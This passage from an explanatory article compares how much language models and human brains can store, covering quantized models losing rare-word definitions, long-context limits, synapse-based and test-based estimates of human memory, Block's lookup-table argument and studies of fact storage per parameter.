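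In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one of them. However, a model could also pass the test without any link from the club to the band. When "Oasis" is one of four bands listed, the model can check each band in the forward direction by recalling where that band played its first gig.

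Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found some support for this explanation in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse, and the trained networks appeared to store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. The second entry adds no information in Shannon's sense, because anyone who knows that Alice's husband is Bob can work out who Bob's wife is. If the network needs the second entry anyway, it uses extra space to make the same information retrievable in either direction.

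### Rare words in heavily compressed models

People who run language models on their own computers often download versions compressed to fewer bits per parameter. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested how this compression affects a model's vocabulary. It covered 27 models with 350 million to 14 billion parameters, each at several levels of compression, down to about 2.6 bits per parameter for most of them.

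The test used 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous". The model had to write three sentences that included a given word and, in a separate task, define the word in one sentence. A program checked the definitions against a list of about seven synonyms or phrases per word. Two other language models also graded all roughly 98,400 definitions, and each agreed with a human reviewer on 62 of 65 sampled definitions.

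At full precision, Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. At 2.6 bits per parameter, it denied that "dirge" was an official English word, but it still used the word in a sentence: "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". The results below compare six models before and after compression to about 2.6 bits:

| Model | Parameters, billions | Sentences that included the word | Correct definitions |
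|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 1.0 | 91% → 89% | 84% → 48% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 1.2 | 97% → 93% | 72% → 37% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 78% → 53% | 87% → 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 96% → 92% | 89% → 77% |
| Phi-3.5 | 3.8 | 97% → 0% | 94% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 95% → 91% | 90% → 87% |

Every model with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost 20% to 67% of its correct definitions at the strongest compression tested. Most models with more than 3 billion parameters lost few, although three compressed files, including the one for Phi-3.5, were unusable. At about 4 bits, the standard version of every model with at least 1 billion parameters kept its definitions.

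The losses were greatest for rare words. LFM2.5-1.2B lost 49% of its correct definitions of rare words and 8% of those for 100 common words, a drop that could be due to chance. Perplexity, the usual quality check, would not have revealed the difference between models. It rose by 48% for Granite-4.0-H-1B and 45% for Qwen2.5-7B, but Granite lost 44% of its definitions and Qwen lost 4%.

File size did not predict how many definitions a model lost either. Two companies compressed the same 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model to the same nominal precision, but one version lost 61% of its definitions and the other lost 44%.

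These results don't show whether compression destroyed the missing definitions or left traces in the files that the model could no longer use. A multiple-choice test, or a passage that led up to the definition, could help distinguish the two. The sentence task was a weak test of memory, because the prompt supplied the word and the model only had to copy it. The comparison does show that a model can keep writing fluently after it has lost the use of much of its knowledge, so a user may not notice the loss.

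### How much text a model can use at once

A language model can also draw on its context, the text that a user or a program gives it. Developers advertise a maximum context length, called the context window. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists a window of 1.05 million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 million for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *War and Peace*, at about 753,000 tokens, would fit into either.

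A language model's context window is a form of raw capacity. It limits how much text the model will accept, but the model may not be able to use all of it. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 11 models on questions about documents. Their accuracy fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points when the text grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens.

A model's performance can drop suddenly as the text grows. GLM 4.7 lost 3 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, but at 200,000 it was 29 points below its starting level. It also invented answers to 47% of the questions about people or things that didn't exist, while its predecessor, GLM 4.6, did so for nearly three-quarters of them. As the text grew, performance fell most on questions that required combining information from several documents.

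More capable models also have trouble with some tasks. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on texts of 128,000 tokens and more. Many did quite well on the basic tasks, but all of them did much worse as the tasks became harder. How much text a model can use therefore depends on the task. A model may find one unusual sentence in a text that is far too long for it to compare every paragraph with every other.

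*The Position Curse* (2026) reports that language models also struggle to locate the last few items in a list. Finding an item by its position is a form of retrieval by address, which ordinary disks do reliably.

### Search tools and databases

These limits matter less if a model has a search tool. It can then turn a question into a query, open the matching files, and read only the relevant passages. The disk still locates data by block number, but the model can retrieve it by content. This is the best argument for counting disk space, because a few hundred dollars would then add terabytes to a model's memory.

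Belcak and colleagues provide evidence for this view. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on long tasks with short contexts, usually 16,000 to 50,000 tokens. The models could use files and tools, and a procedure called compaction regularly replaced the history of their work with a shorter version. In one set of 824 questions, a model had to search a copy of Wikipedia and combine facts from 2 to 15 articles. Other tests hid facts in texts of up to a million tokens.

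Across these tasks, the models lost little or no accuracy compared with keeping the full history. On long programming tasks, performance didn't collapse even when the models could take only one action before each compaction. Generating a token with a 256,000-token window also costs 3.6 to 7 times as much as with a 16,000-token window, depending on the model.

A model with a small window can therefore work with a much larger store, as long as it can return to it whenever necessary. But the experiment compared long contexts with short ones, and the models had files and tools in both cases. It didn't measure how much the files themselves helped, or test the models with a disk full of mostly irrelevant material.

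A terabyte of plain text contains about 300 billion tokens, so even a model with a million-token window can read only about one part in 300,000 at a time. Finding the right part is easy if a lawyer asks for the contract with a particular client, because the client's name is in the text. It is harder if she asks how many of the firm's contracts leave its clients with unlimited liability. A search that returns the ten best matches can't answer that question. The model would have to go through every contract and keep a running count, which for a full terabyte would take about six million contexts of 50,000 tokens each.

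A search also needs a cue, as the man in Byrnes's example did to recall his friend's drawing. A model can't look up a useful connection unless something in its parameters or context suggests that the connection might exist. Calderon and colleagues similarly argue that a model still needs knowledge in its parameters for fluency, speed and combining facts from different areas.

The index that makes a search fast takes up space too. It may contain nothing that isn't already in the files, so it is redundant, but without it much of the disk may be useless in practice. (The cognitive scientist Thomas Landauer thought that spare hardware might help people recall things as well.)

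The invented law firm would gain more from improving its index than from buying a second disk. If a fifth of the 50 GB missing from the index is contracts, the same share as in the files the program could find, indexing it would raise the useful total from 30 GB to 40 GB. A second disk would add nothing to that total if the program couldn't find the files on it.

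## How much a human brain holds: synapse counts and measured memory

Estimates of how much a human brain can remember differ by a factor of ten million or more, largely because they measure different things. A hardware estimate counts the brain's synapses and assigns some number of bits to each. A functional estimate infers capacity from what people remember in tests. For the law firm's disk, the hardware estimate would be the 1,000 GB on its label. The functional estimate, based on asking the program questions about contracts, would be at most 30 GB.

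### Impulses, synapses and bytes

John von Neumann made one of the earliest and largest hardware estimates in *The Computer and the Brain*: 10²⁰ bits, or 12.5 million terabytes. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains that this is the number of impulses the brain's nerve cells conduct in a lifetime. It would equal the amount stored only if every impulse left one permanent bit, and Merkle thought the figure was almost certainly too high.

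Later estimates of the brain's capacity count synapses. The counts available to Merkle ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, so estimates based on the same number of bits per synapse could still differ by a factor of 100.

The popular range of 10 to 100 TB has little evidence behind it. AI Impacts took it from a 2012 article by Forrest Wickman, who reported that most computational neuroscientists' estimates fell within it. Wickman explained that 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each make 100 trillion synapses, which would hold 100 TB at one byte per synapse. He also mentioned outlying guesses of 1 TB and 2.5 petabytes (2,500 TB). Gizmodo and the Russian newspaper compared those two figures with hard drives and smartphones.

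AI Impacts' own count of 180 to 320 trillion synapses would give 180 to 320 TB by the same method. The group kept the lower range because it couldn't tell whether the neuroscientists disagreed about the number of synapses or the bits in each, so it didn't know what to correct. It also doubted the method, since some synapses may store nothing, some information may be stored outside synapses, and synapses may not vary independently (two that always change together hold no more information than one).

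The byte is a guess too. It implies that a synapse has 256 different strengths and that the brain can tell them apart.

### Twenty-six sizes of synapse

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used rat brain tissue to try to measure how many distinct strengths a synapse can have. Their main sample was a block of hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres, about the size of a red blood cell. They reconstructed it in three dimensions from electron microscope images and found 449 synapses.

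Most of the synapses were on spines, small knobs on the branches (dendrites) where a neuron receives signals. A larger spine generally has a stronger synapse, so the volume of the spine's head can stand in for strength. But a wide range of sizes doesn't prove that a synapse stores much information, because most of the variation could be random.

To measure the random part, the researchers looked for places where one neuron's outgoing fibre, or axon, formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had the same signals on both sides, so anything the brain recorded in one should also be in the other, and any difference in size is noise. They found 17 pairs, 10 in the block and 7 in two other rats. The two spine heads in each pair were nearly identical in size, with a typical standard deviation of 8.3% of the pair's mean. Spines that shared an axon but were on different dendrites matched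 no better than spines paired at random.

The largest spine head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. The researchers then asked how many steps fit into that range if each step has to stand out from the noise:

N = log 60 ÷ log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

A synapse with 26 possible sizes can store about 4.7 bits, since that is log₂ 26. The 1.015 comes from a convention in psychology that counts two sizes as different if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time. That threshold is lenient, but a stricter one changes the result little. At 76%, the researchers got 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. Putting 95% into the same formula gives 14 or 15 sizes and 3.9 bits.

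A neuron can't measure a synapse directly, as an electron microscope can. Many synapses don't respond to most of the impulses that reach them. One that responds to a tenth of them would have to average over about 1,300 impulses to set its size to within 8.3%, which takes 22 minutes at one impulse a second. Reading the strength back is subject to the same randomness, and Bartol and colleagues acknowledge that a single impulse can't do it. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* therefore treats the logarithm of the number of states as an upper limit, which only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could be sure of reaching, whereas a network has to retrieve its memories from the activity of its neurons.

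The same group later repeated the measurement with a more precise method and got 4.1 to 4.6 bits, according to Live Science's *The brain can store nearly 10 times more data than previously thought*. This agrees well with the first result, but it too comes from a very small piece of rat hippocampus. Nobody knows how well it applies to a whole rat brain, let alone a human one.

Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected published spine measurements from several mammals, including humans, and calculated the entropy of the sizes. It was about 2 to 3 bits per spine for volume and surface area, and 4 to 5 bits for length. The higher figure for length doesn't necessarily mean more memory, because random variation also has high entropy. In Bartol and colleagues' spine pairs, neck lengths did not match well, so much of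 the variation in length may be unrelated to the signals a synapse has received.

### How 4.7 bits became a petabyte

The Salk Institute's press release *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* (2016) said that the 2015 study raised estimates of the brain's capacity to "at least a petabyte". Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* put it at around a quadrillion bytes, or one petabyte.

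But 4.7 bits is less than the 8 bits the older estimates assigned to each synapse. With Wickman's 100 trillion synapses, the new measurement lowers the estimate of the brain's capacity from 100 TB to 59 TB. The press release gives no calculation for its petabyte figure, which would require 1.7 quadrillion synapses at 4.7 bits each, five to nine times as many as AI Impacts counted.

The factor of ten seems to come from counting sizes. Researchers had previously sorted synapses into small, medium and large, and 26 sizes is nearly nine times as many as three. In the press release, Bartol speaks of ten times more "discrete sizes". But a synapse with three possible sizes can store log₂ 3 = 1.6 bits, so going from 3 sizes to 26 only triples the information.

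The factor of ten returned with the second measurement in 2024. Live Science used it in a headline, and Sankaran (2024) applied it to people in The Independent article *Human brain can hold 10 times more information than previously thought*. Bartol had been more careful, telling Scientific American in 2016 that a precise measurement of the whole brain's capacity was "still a long way off".

### The claim of 10⁸⁴³² bits

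*Discovering the Capacity of Human Memory* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2003) makes a far larger error of the same kind, putting the brain's capacity at about 10⁸⁴³² bits. Techdirt's *Brain Still Has A Bit More Memory Than Computers* (2003) changed the bits to bytes and compared them with the 10¹² bytes of the largest computer memories. One of the site's readers pointed out that the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and that physicists put its total storage capacity at about 10¹²⁰ bits. The brain is part of the universe, so its capacity can't be larger than the universe's.

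Another reader replied, almost certainly correctly, that the neuroscientists were counting the possible states of the connections. Wang and colleagues hold that the brain represents memories by connections between neurons. If one neuron connects to 1,000 others out of 10¹¹, there are about 10¹¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to pick those 1,000 in order. The order doesn't matter, so we divide by the number of ways to arrange 1,000 items, which is about 10²⁵⁶⁸. This gives about 10⁸⁴³², which matches all four digits of Wang and colleagues' exponent and is unlikely to be a coincidence.

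The number 10⁸⁴³² counts possible arrangements, and the number of bits is its base-2 logarithm. A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, but its owner has to remember only four digits, or about 13 bits. By the same calculation, a neuron's choice of partners can store about 28,000 bits, and 100 billion neurons can store 2.8 quadrillion bits, or 350 TB. This correction brings the most extravagant estimate of human memory down to only slightly more than the one AI Impacts would get from its own synapse count.

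Even the 350 TB estimate is generous, because it assumes that any neuron can connect to any other. If each neuron's 1,000 connections were limited to 10,000 neighbours, they would hold about 4,700 bits, and the whole brain would hold 59 TB. *Morpho-electric diversity of human hippocampal CA1 pyramidal neurons* uses a similar method to estimate the memory capacity of human neurons, taking the logarithm of the number of ways to arrange their inputs.

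Wang (2007) repeated the claim in *The OAR Model of Neural Informatics*. An online copy of the abstract has lost the exponent's formatting, so it gives human memory as "108,432 bits", or about five pages of plain text, instead of 10^8,432 bits.

The hardware estimates, with the logarithm taken where necessary, are:

| What someone counted | Bits for each | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Impulses in a lifetime (von Neumann) | 1 | 12,500,000 TB |
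| 100 trillion synapses (Wickman) | 8 | 100 TB |
| 180–320 trillion synapses (AI Impacts) | 8 | 180–320 TB |
| The same synapses, with the bits from Bartol and colleagues | 4.7 | 106–188 TB |
| The same synapses, with the bits from Karbowski and Urban | 2–3 | 45–120 TB |
| Choices of 1,000 partners for 100 billion neurons | 28,000 | 350 TB |

Apart from von Neumann's, these estimates lie within a factor of eight of one another. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates rely on similar synapse counts and treat every distinguishable state as memory.

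### What people remember when someone tests them

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, used several methods that didn't involve synapses to estimate the information that a normal adult has learned from experience and still holds in long-term memory. The results were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, which is 1/8,000 of the capacity of the law firm's disk.

Merkle describes the experiments behind the best-known method. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. After a delay of minutes to days, they took a test, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would help. In many cases, people who had never seen the material also took the test, and Landauer used the difference between the groups to exclude answers anyone could have guessed. He then divided the information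 remembered by the time spent learning it and got close to 2 bits a second for every kind of material.

Seventy years of 16-hour days contain about 1.5 billion seconds. At 2 bits a second, a person who forgot nothing would collect 2.9 billion bits, or about 370 MB. Landauer also used measured rates of forgetting. Merkle considers the final estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten or so. Even with that error, it is far below any hardware estimate.

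Turning a test score into bits requires an assumption about how memory works. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, explain that Landauer assumed memory gives each picture a random code. If the codes are short, a new picture will often share a code with an old one, and the person will wrongly recognise it. For someone who has seen 2,500 pictures, about 91% of new ones would look familiar with 10-bit codes, which allow only 1,024 possibilities, but about 14% would with 14-bit codes. The code length can therefore be estimated from the rate of mistakes, and Landauer put it at 10 to 14 bits per picture.

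In *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) tested people on pictures of 2,500 objects. According to Mollica and Piantadosi, the researchers' estimate corresponds to 13.8 bits per picture. At that rate, all 2,500 pictures would take up about 4 kilobytes.

A 14-bit code holds too little information to draw a kettle, but it is just long enough to explain how people tell pictures they have seen from new ones. A test that required more detail would require a longer code, and Brady and colleagues found that people do remember details of the objects. A functional estimate of this type is a lower limit because it includes only the information needed to pass the test.

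Hunter criticized Landauer's estimate in detail in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), published in the same journal. Landauer replied in the same issue with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). The title restricts the claim to what people have in memory. On that reading, 10⁹ bits is not a limit on what a person could learn, and it doesn't indicate how much hardware a brain needs to learn it.

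### The information in a language

Mollica and Piantadosi applied the functional approach to an adult's knowledge of English. For each part of the language, they estimated how uncertain a learner is at the start, subtracted the uncertainty that remains in adults, and counted the difference as information learned. They aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

| Part of the language | Best guess, bits | Range, bits |
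|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 375–1,500 |
| Pronunciation of 40,000 words and idioms | 400,000 | 200,000–640,000 |
| Meanings of the words | 12,000,000 | 550,000–40,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 | 40,000–120,000 |
| Syntax | 697 | 134–1,394 |
| Total | 12,500,000 | 790,000–41,000,000 |

A person's knowledge of a language totals about 1.6 megabytes. Learning it over 18 years means learning an average of about 1,900 bits a day. Syntax takes up less space than one of the 64-token random strings that researchers use to test a neural network's memory.

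The pronunciation figure depends on how well the learner can predict the sounds of English, as Shannon's estimates for printed text depended on the predictor. A model that used only the frequency of each sound needed 43 bits per word, and one that used groups of four sounds needed 16. The researchers guessed that an even better predictor would need about 10. Landauer had used 30 to 50 bits per word when he estimated the vocabulary of Stanford students.

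Word meanings account for 96% of the total and are its least certain part. Mollica and Piantadosi modeled each meaning as a small region in a many-dimensional space. Someone who learns the word "accordion" can rule out most of that space but may still be unsure whether a concertina counts. Measurements on a database of English words suggested that learning a word supplies 0.5 to 2 bits per dimension. The best guess uses 1 bit per dimension, 300 dimensions and 40,000 words, which makes 12 million bits. Earlier studies had estimated 100 to 500 dimensions.

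The lower limit assumes that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to match each to a word. The number of possible matchings is 40,000 × 39,999 × 39,998 and so on down to 1, and the logarithm of that is about 550,000 bits. Learning an adult's vocabulary would then take 22 times fewer bits than if children had to learn the concepts too.

To measure what people know about word frequency, the researchers asked 251 people which of two words was more common, 190 times each, and 76.6% of the answers were right. They reasoned that people sort words into about four levels of frequency and answer wrongly when both words are in the same level, which happens a quarter of the time. But someone who can't tell two words apart will still guess right half the time. Allowing for that gives about two levels, or roughly 1 bit per word instead of 2. A second analysis, based on which frequencies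 people confused, also suggested four levels, so the original figure may be right. The choice between the two figures changes the total by less than half a percent.

At 12.5 million bits, a language takes up about 1% of Landauer's estimate for everything a person remembers. The two figures are compatible, but both are too imprecise for that to be strong evidence for either.

### Ten bits a second

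A third functional approach measures how quickly people use information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) surveys nearly a century of research on tasks such as typing, movement, perception and memorisation. Scientific American's report on the survey puts the rate at about 5 to 20 bits a second, averaging roughly 10. The senses take in about 10⁹ bits a second, a hundred million times that average.

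*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains what the 10 bits represent. For a typist, the rate is the number of characters per second multiplied by the entropy of each character. At Shannon's one bit per character, ten characters a second makes 10 bits a second. Pressing a different key changes the text and therefore counts. Pressing the same key harder doesn't count for a typist, although it would for a pianist, and blinking between keystrokes doesn't count either. (Zheng and Meister half-joke that typing with a brain implant may eventually become as fast as making a phone call.)

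If a person stored everything at 10 bits a second, 70 years of waking life would produce about 15 billion bits, or 1.8 GB. Zheng says a lifetime's learning would fit comfortably on a small thumb drive. The 1.8 GB total is five times what Landauer's rate would give, which is plausible because people forget much of the information they act on. Someone who copies out a page of text uses every letter but may not remember a sentence of it.

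### Why the two kinds of estimate are so far apart

Ten terabytes is 80,000 times Landauer's estimate of 10⁹ bits, and 2.5 petabytes is 20 million times that estimate. A brain with 100 trillion synapses has 100,000 synapses for each bit in the estimate.

Interference between memories probably accounts for part of the difference. A Hopfield network can recall about 0.14 bits per connection, if each direction between two neurons counts separately, as it does in a brain. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would hold 14 trillion retrievable bits. This is a thirty-fourth of the total at 4.7 bits each, but still 14,000 times Landauer's figure. The brain may well store memories better or worse than a Hopfield network does.

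Merkle emphasises redundancy, and the pairs of nearly identical synapses in Bartol and colleagues' study are a direct example. According to the Salk Institute, such pairs occur about 10% of the time in the hippocampus, so they can't explain much of the gap by themselves. But a brain may also spread each memory over many synapses that don't look alike. Karbowski and Urban point out that small spines can vanish within days, although memories can last for years. In some theoretical models, the information is in the overall pattern of connections, which takes extra space but means that losing any one synapse hardly matters.

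Landauer's tests also left out a great deal, including, as Merkle notes, what people learn when they learn to ride a bicycle. A tennis player may spend ten years adjusting her serve and still be unable to answer a true-or-false question about what her wrist does. Paul Reber, a memory researcher at Northwestern University, told Scientific American that the brain also has to hold information on how to speak, move, and feel and express emotions, which makes the total almost impossible to quantify.

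Skills and perception could fill a lot of space. At 10⁹ bits a second, input from the senses would fill 100 TB in about nine days. A brain that kept only one bit in every 1,800 would fill the same space in 70 years of waking life. No one has shown that brains keep this much, but tests of memory for facts and pictures can't rule it out.

Alternatively, most of the capacity may stay empty. Reber compares the brain to an iPod with infinite storage, whose owner still has to buy and upload every song. At Landauer's 2 bits a second, filling 100 TB would take about 13 million years. On this view, the limit on memory is how fast people can store things, and the number of synapses is a poor measure of how much anyone knows.

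Landauer speculated that people might recall facts flexibly and creatively *because* they have much more hardware than their memories strictly require. A person can reach the same memory from a smell, a name or half a tune, whereas some language models can't recall who Bob's wife is unless they have seen the fact stated with Bob first. If the brain keeps separate routes to a memory from many cues, the extra routes take up synapses. Merkle concluded from Landauer's small estimate of human memory that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than computers had in 1988. But if Landauer was right about recall, such a machine would also need the apparently spare hardware.

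## Why more stored knowledge need not mean better reasoning

With enough storage, a machine could answer questions without reasoning, by looking up every answer in a table. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described such a machine to show that sensible conversation doesn't prove intelligence.

He was arguing against a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On this definition, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. "Intelligent" here means able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than average.

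### A table of every conversation

Block imagines programmers who write out every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one side always makes sense. To keep that side's replies consistent, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

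The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences. Block supposes ("utterly arbitrarily") that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation has perhaps 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations.

A tree takes less space than a list, because it stores each shared opening only once. It needs a single reply for each series of remarks the judge could have made so far. Choosing one reply from 10¹⁵ sentences takes log₂ 10¹⁵, or about 50 bits. Leaving out the space for an index, the tree grows like this:

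| Remarks by the judge | Replies to store | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2 | 10³⁰ | 5 × 10³¹ |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ | 5 × 10⁹¹ |
| 8 | 10¹²⁰ | 5 × 10¹²¹ |
| 50 (one hour) | 10⁷⁵⁰ | 5 × 10⁷⁵¹ |

A table that can answer one remark needs about 6,200 TB, or 62 times AI Impacts' upper estimate of a human brain's storage. By the sixth remark, the table has more entries than the observable universe has atoms. By the eighth, it exceeds the 10¹²⁰ bits that physicists give as the universe's storage capacity.

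The table's information content could be a tiny fraction of its size. Suppose the programmers derive every reply from a complete psychological theory of Aunt Bertha, without making any random choices. A short program could then rebuild the table from the theory and a description of her state of mind. If the theory and description fit into 100 TB, the table contains at most slightly more than 100 TB of information, even though the table itself is too large to store in a universe like ours.

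Block concludes that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He therefore holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. The processing needn't resemble ours, since Martians who behaved like people but had differently organised minds could still be intelligent. Block thinks intelligence requires "richness" of processing, perhaps including general principles for learning and solving problems, but admits he can't say exactly what this richness is.

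### Replies to Block

Block argues that his counterexample only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, so it doesn't matter if the table can't actually exist. He also suggests shrinking the table by restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or by combining a small tree with stock tricks, such as turning the judge's statements into questions. But he concedes that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size, since "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence".

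If no physical table can cover an hour of unrestricted conversation, a real machine that converses well for an hour must be working out at least some of its replies. Good conversation can therefore be strong evidence of some kind of processing, even if, as Block argues, it doesn't logically guarantee intelligence.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that the definition of intelligence require a system to reply sensibly while avoiding exponential growth in the resources it needs. Block thinks this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the system. He adds that if the system only has to postpone the growth for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the growth altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also only postpone it.

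Another reply is to accept that the table is intelligent. Michael Dummett held that a robot that behaved like a speaker of a language would deserve as much credit as a person for understanding it, even if its mechanisms were entirely different. Block responds with a story about a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliant chess, but nobody who learned of his method would call him a genius. Block thinks the table would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, without copying anyone, because looking up entries is such elementary processing.

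*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows this. Block had considered one possible behavioural sign, that a table written last year can't discuss this week's news, but answered that an intelligent person who had spent 25 years on a desert island couldn't either.

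### Facts and procedures

Addition shows how much storage a procedure can save. A table of the sums of every pair of three-digit numbers, including those with leading zeros, has a million entries and fills about 1.4 megabytes. For ten-digit numbers, the table would have 10²⁰ entries and fill roughly 440 million terabytes. The method children learn at school fits on a page and works for numbers of any length.

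Reasoning alone cannot give the year in which a particular university opened. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits to store, because it could be any of roughly 500 years. Knowing that the university is in North America might rule out some of them, but a computer still has to store the remaining bits.

Li divides a language model's parameters into three groups, which store facts, procedures such as reasoning, and knowledge of language. Every additional random fact needs more bits, but better training can fit the same procedures into fewer parameters, up to a limit, since each procedure has some shortest description. The division is a useful simplification, but nobody has sorted a real model's parameters this way, and one parameter may serve all three purposes.

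### Capability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much performance models get from each parameter. They define a model's capability density as

capability density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test score. If a model with 2 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density, the ratio of effective size to actual size, is 3.

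To estimate effective sizes, the researchers trained reference models with 5 million to 828 million parameters and measured how their prediction errors on test answers fell as model size and training data increased. Most of these models were too small to do better than guessing on the tests, so the researchers used stronger published models to relate prediction errors to scores. They combined the two relationships to calculate how large a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would have to be to match a given score.

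They applied this to 29 openly available models and five tests covering general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density grew exponentially:

ln(highest density) = 0.007 × days + a constant

It therefore doubled about every 99 days, or 3.3 months (Li uses 3.5 months). For example, MiniCPM, released in February 2024, had only 35% as many parameters as a model from four months earlier but roughly matched its performance. Tsinghua University, where half of the team works, credits improvements in model design, training algorithms and data.

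The trend can't continue indefinitely. A model with 7 billion parameters that halved in size every 3.3 months would have only about 24,000 parameters left after five years. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 85,000 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that the pronunciations of an adult's vocabulary alone take 400,000 bits.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate also depends on the choice of tests and reference models. To estimate effective sizes for large models, they had to extrapolate well beyond the largest reference model they trained. They also found that shrinking an existing model usually lowered its density, so the gains didn't come from deleting spare parameters. This is consistent with Byrnes's remark that shrinking a large model often works better than training a small one, because Xiao and colleagues compared the shrunken models with the originals rather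 than with small models trained from scratch.

### A test of facts alone

If facts can't be compressed the way procedures can, newer models shouldn't store more facts than older models of the same size. Li tested this with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many require the founding year of an institution, while others require a computer scientist's research field and an example of their work. Li excluded questions that a model could answer by reasoning, and later removed 89 ambiguous or wrong ones, leaving 1,311.

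Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used for each token. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that idle parameters can still store facts.

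Li then looked for improvement over time among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If knowledge of facts had followed the Densing Law, they would have risen by 1.29 points a month, or about 15 a year. Li made the same comparison for other tests, using scores that developers had published:

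| Test | Models | Points gained per month at a given size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU, knowledge of many school and university subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

The tests that require the most reasoning improved fastest, while SimpleQA barely changed. The SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the results on Li's own questions. These results don't refute the Densing Law, which describes performance on a different set of tests.

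Models that wrote out intermediate reasoning scored 2.3 points higher on average. The benefit was greatest on moderately obscure facts and disappeared on the most obscure. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact, but it can't recover a random date that the model never stored.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is a preprint by a single author, Li, and its first version had serious problems. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found that the code did not score models as the paper described, and flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. Fixing both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, though they didn't trust that figure either. Li replied that an AI agent had helped produce the work in about four days and that publishing it had been premature.

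Li has since revised the scoring and the questions. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The finding of no improvement over time is much more reliable. It held up in every check Sturb and LawrenceC made, including comparisons between models from the same developer.

Refusals also lower the scores, because "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. At the fifth level of obscurity, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Sonnet 4's lower score may therefore reflect fewer guesses rather than less stored knowledge.

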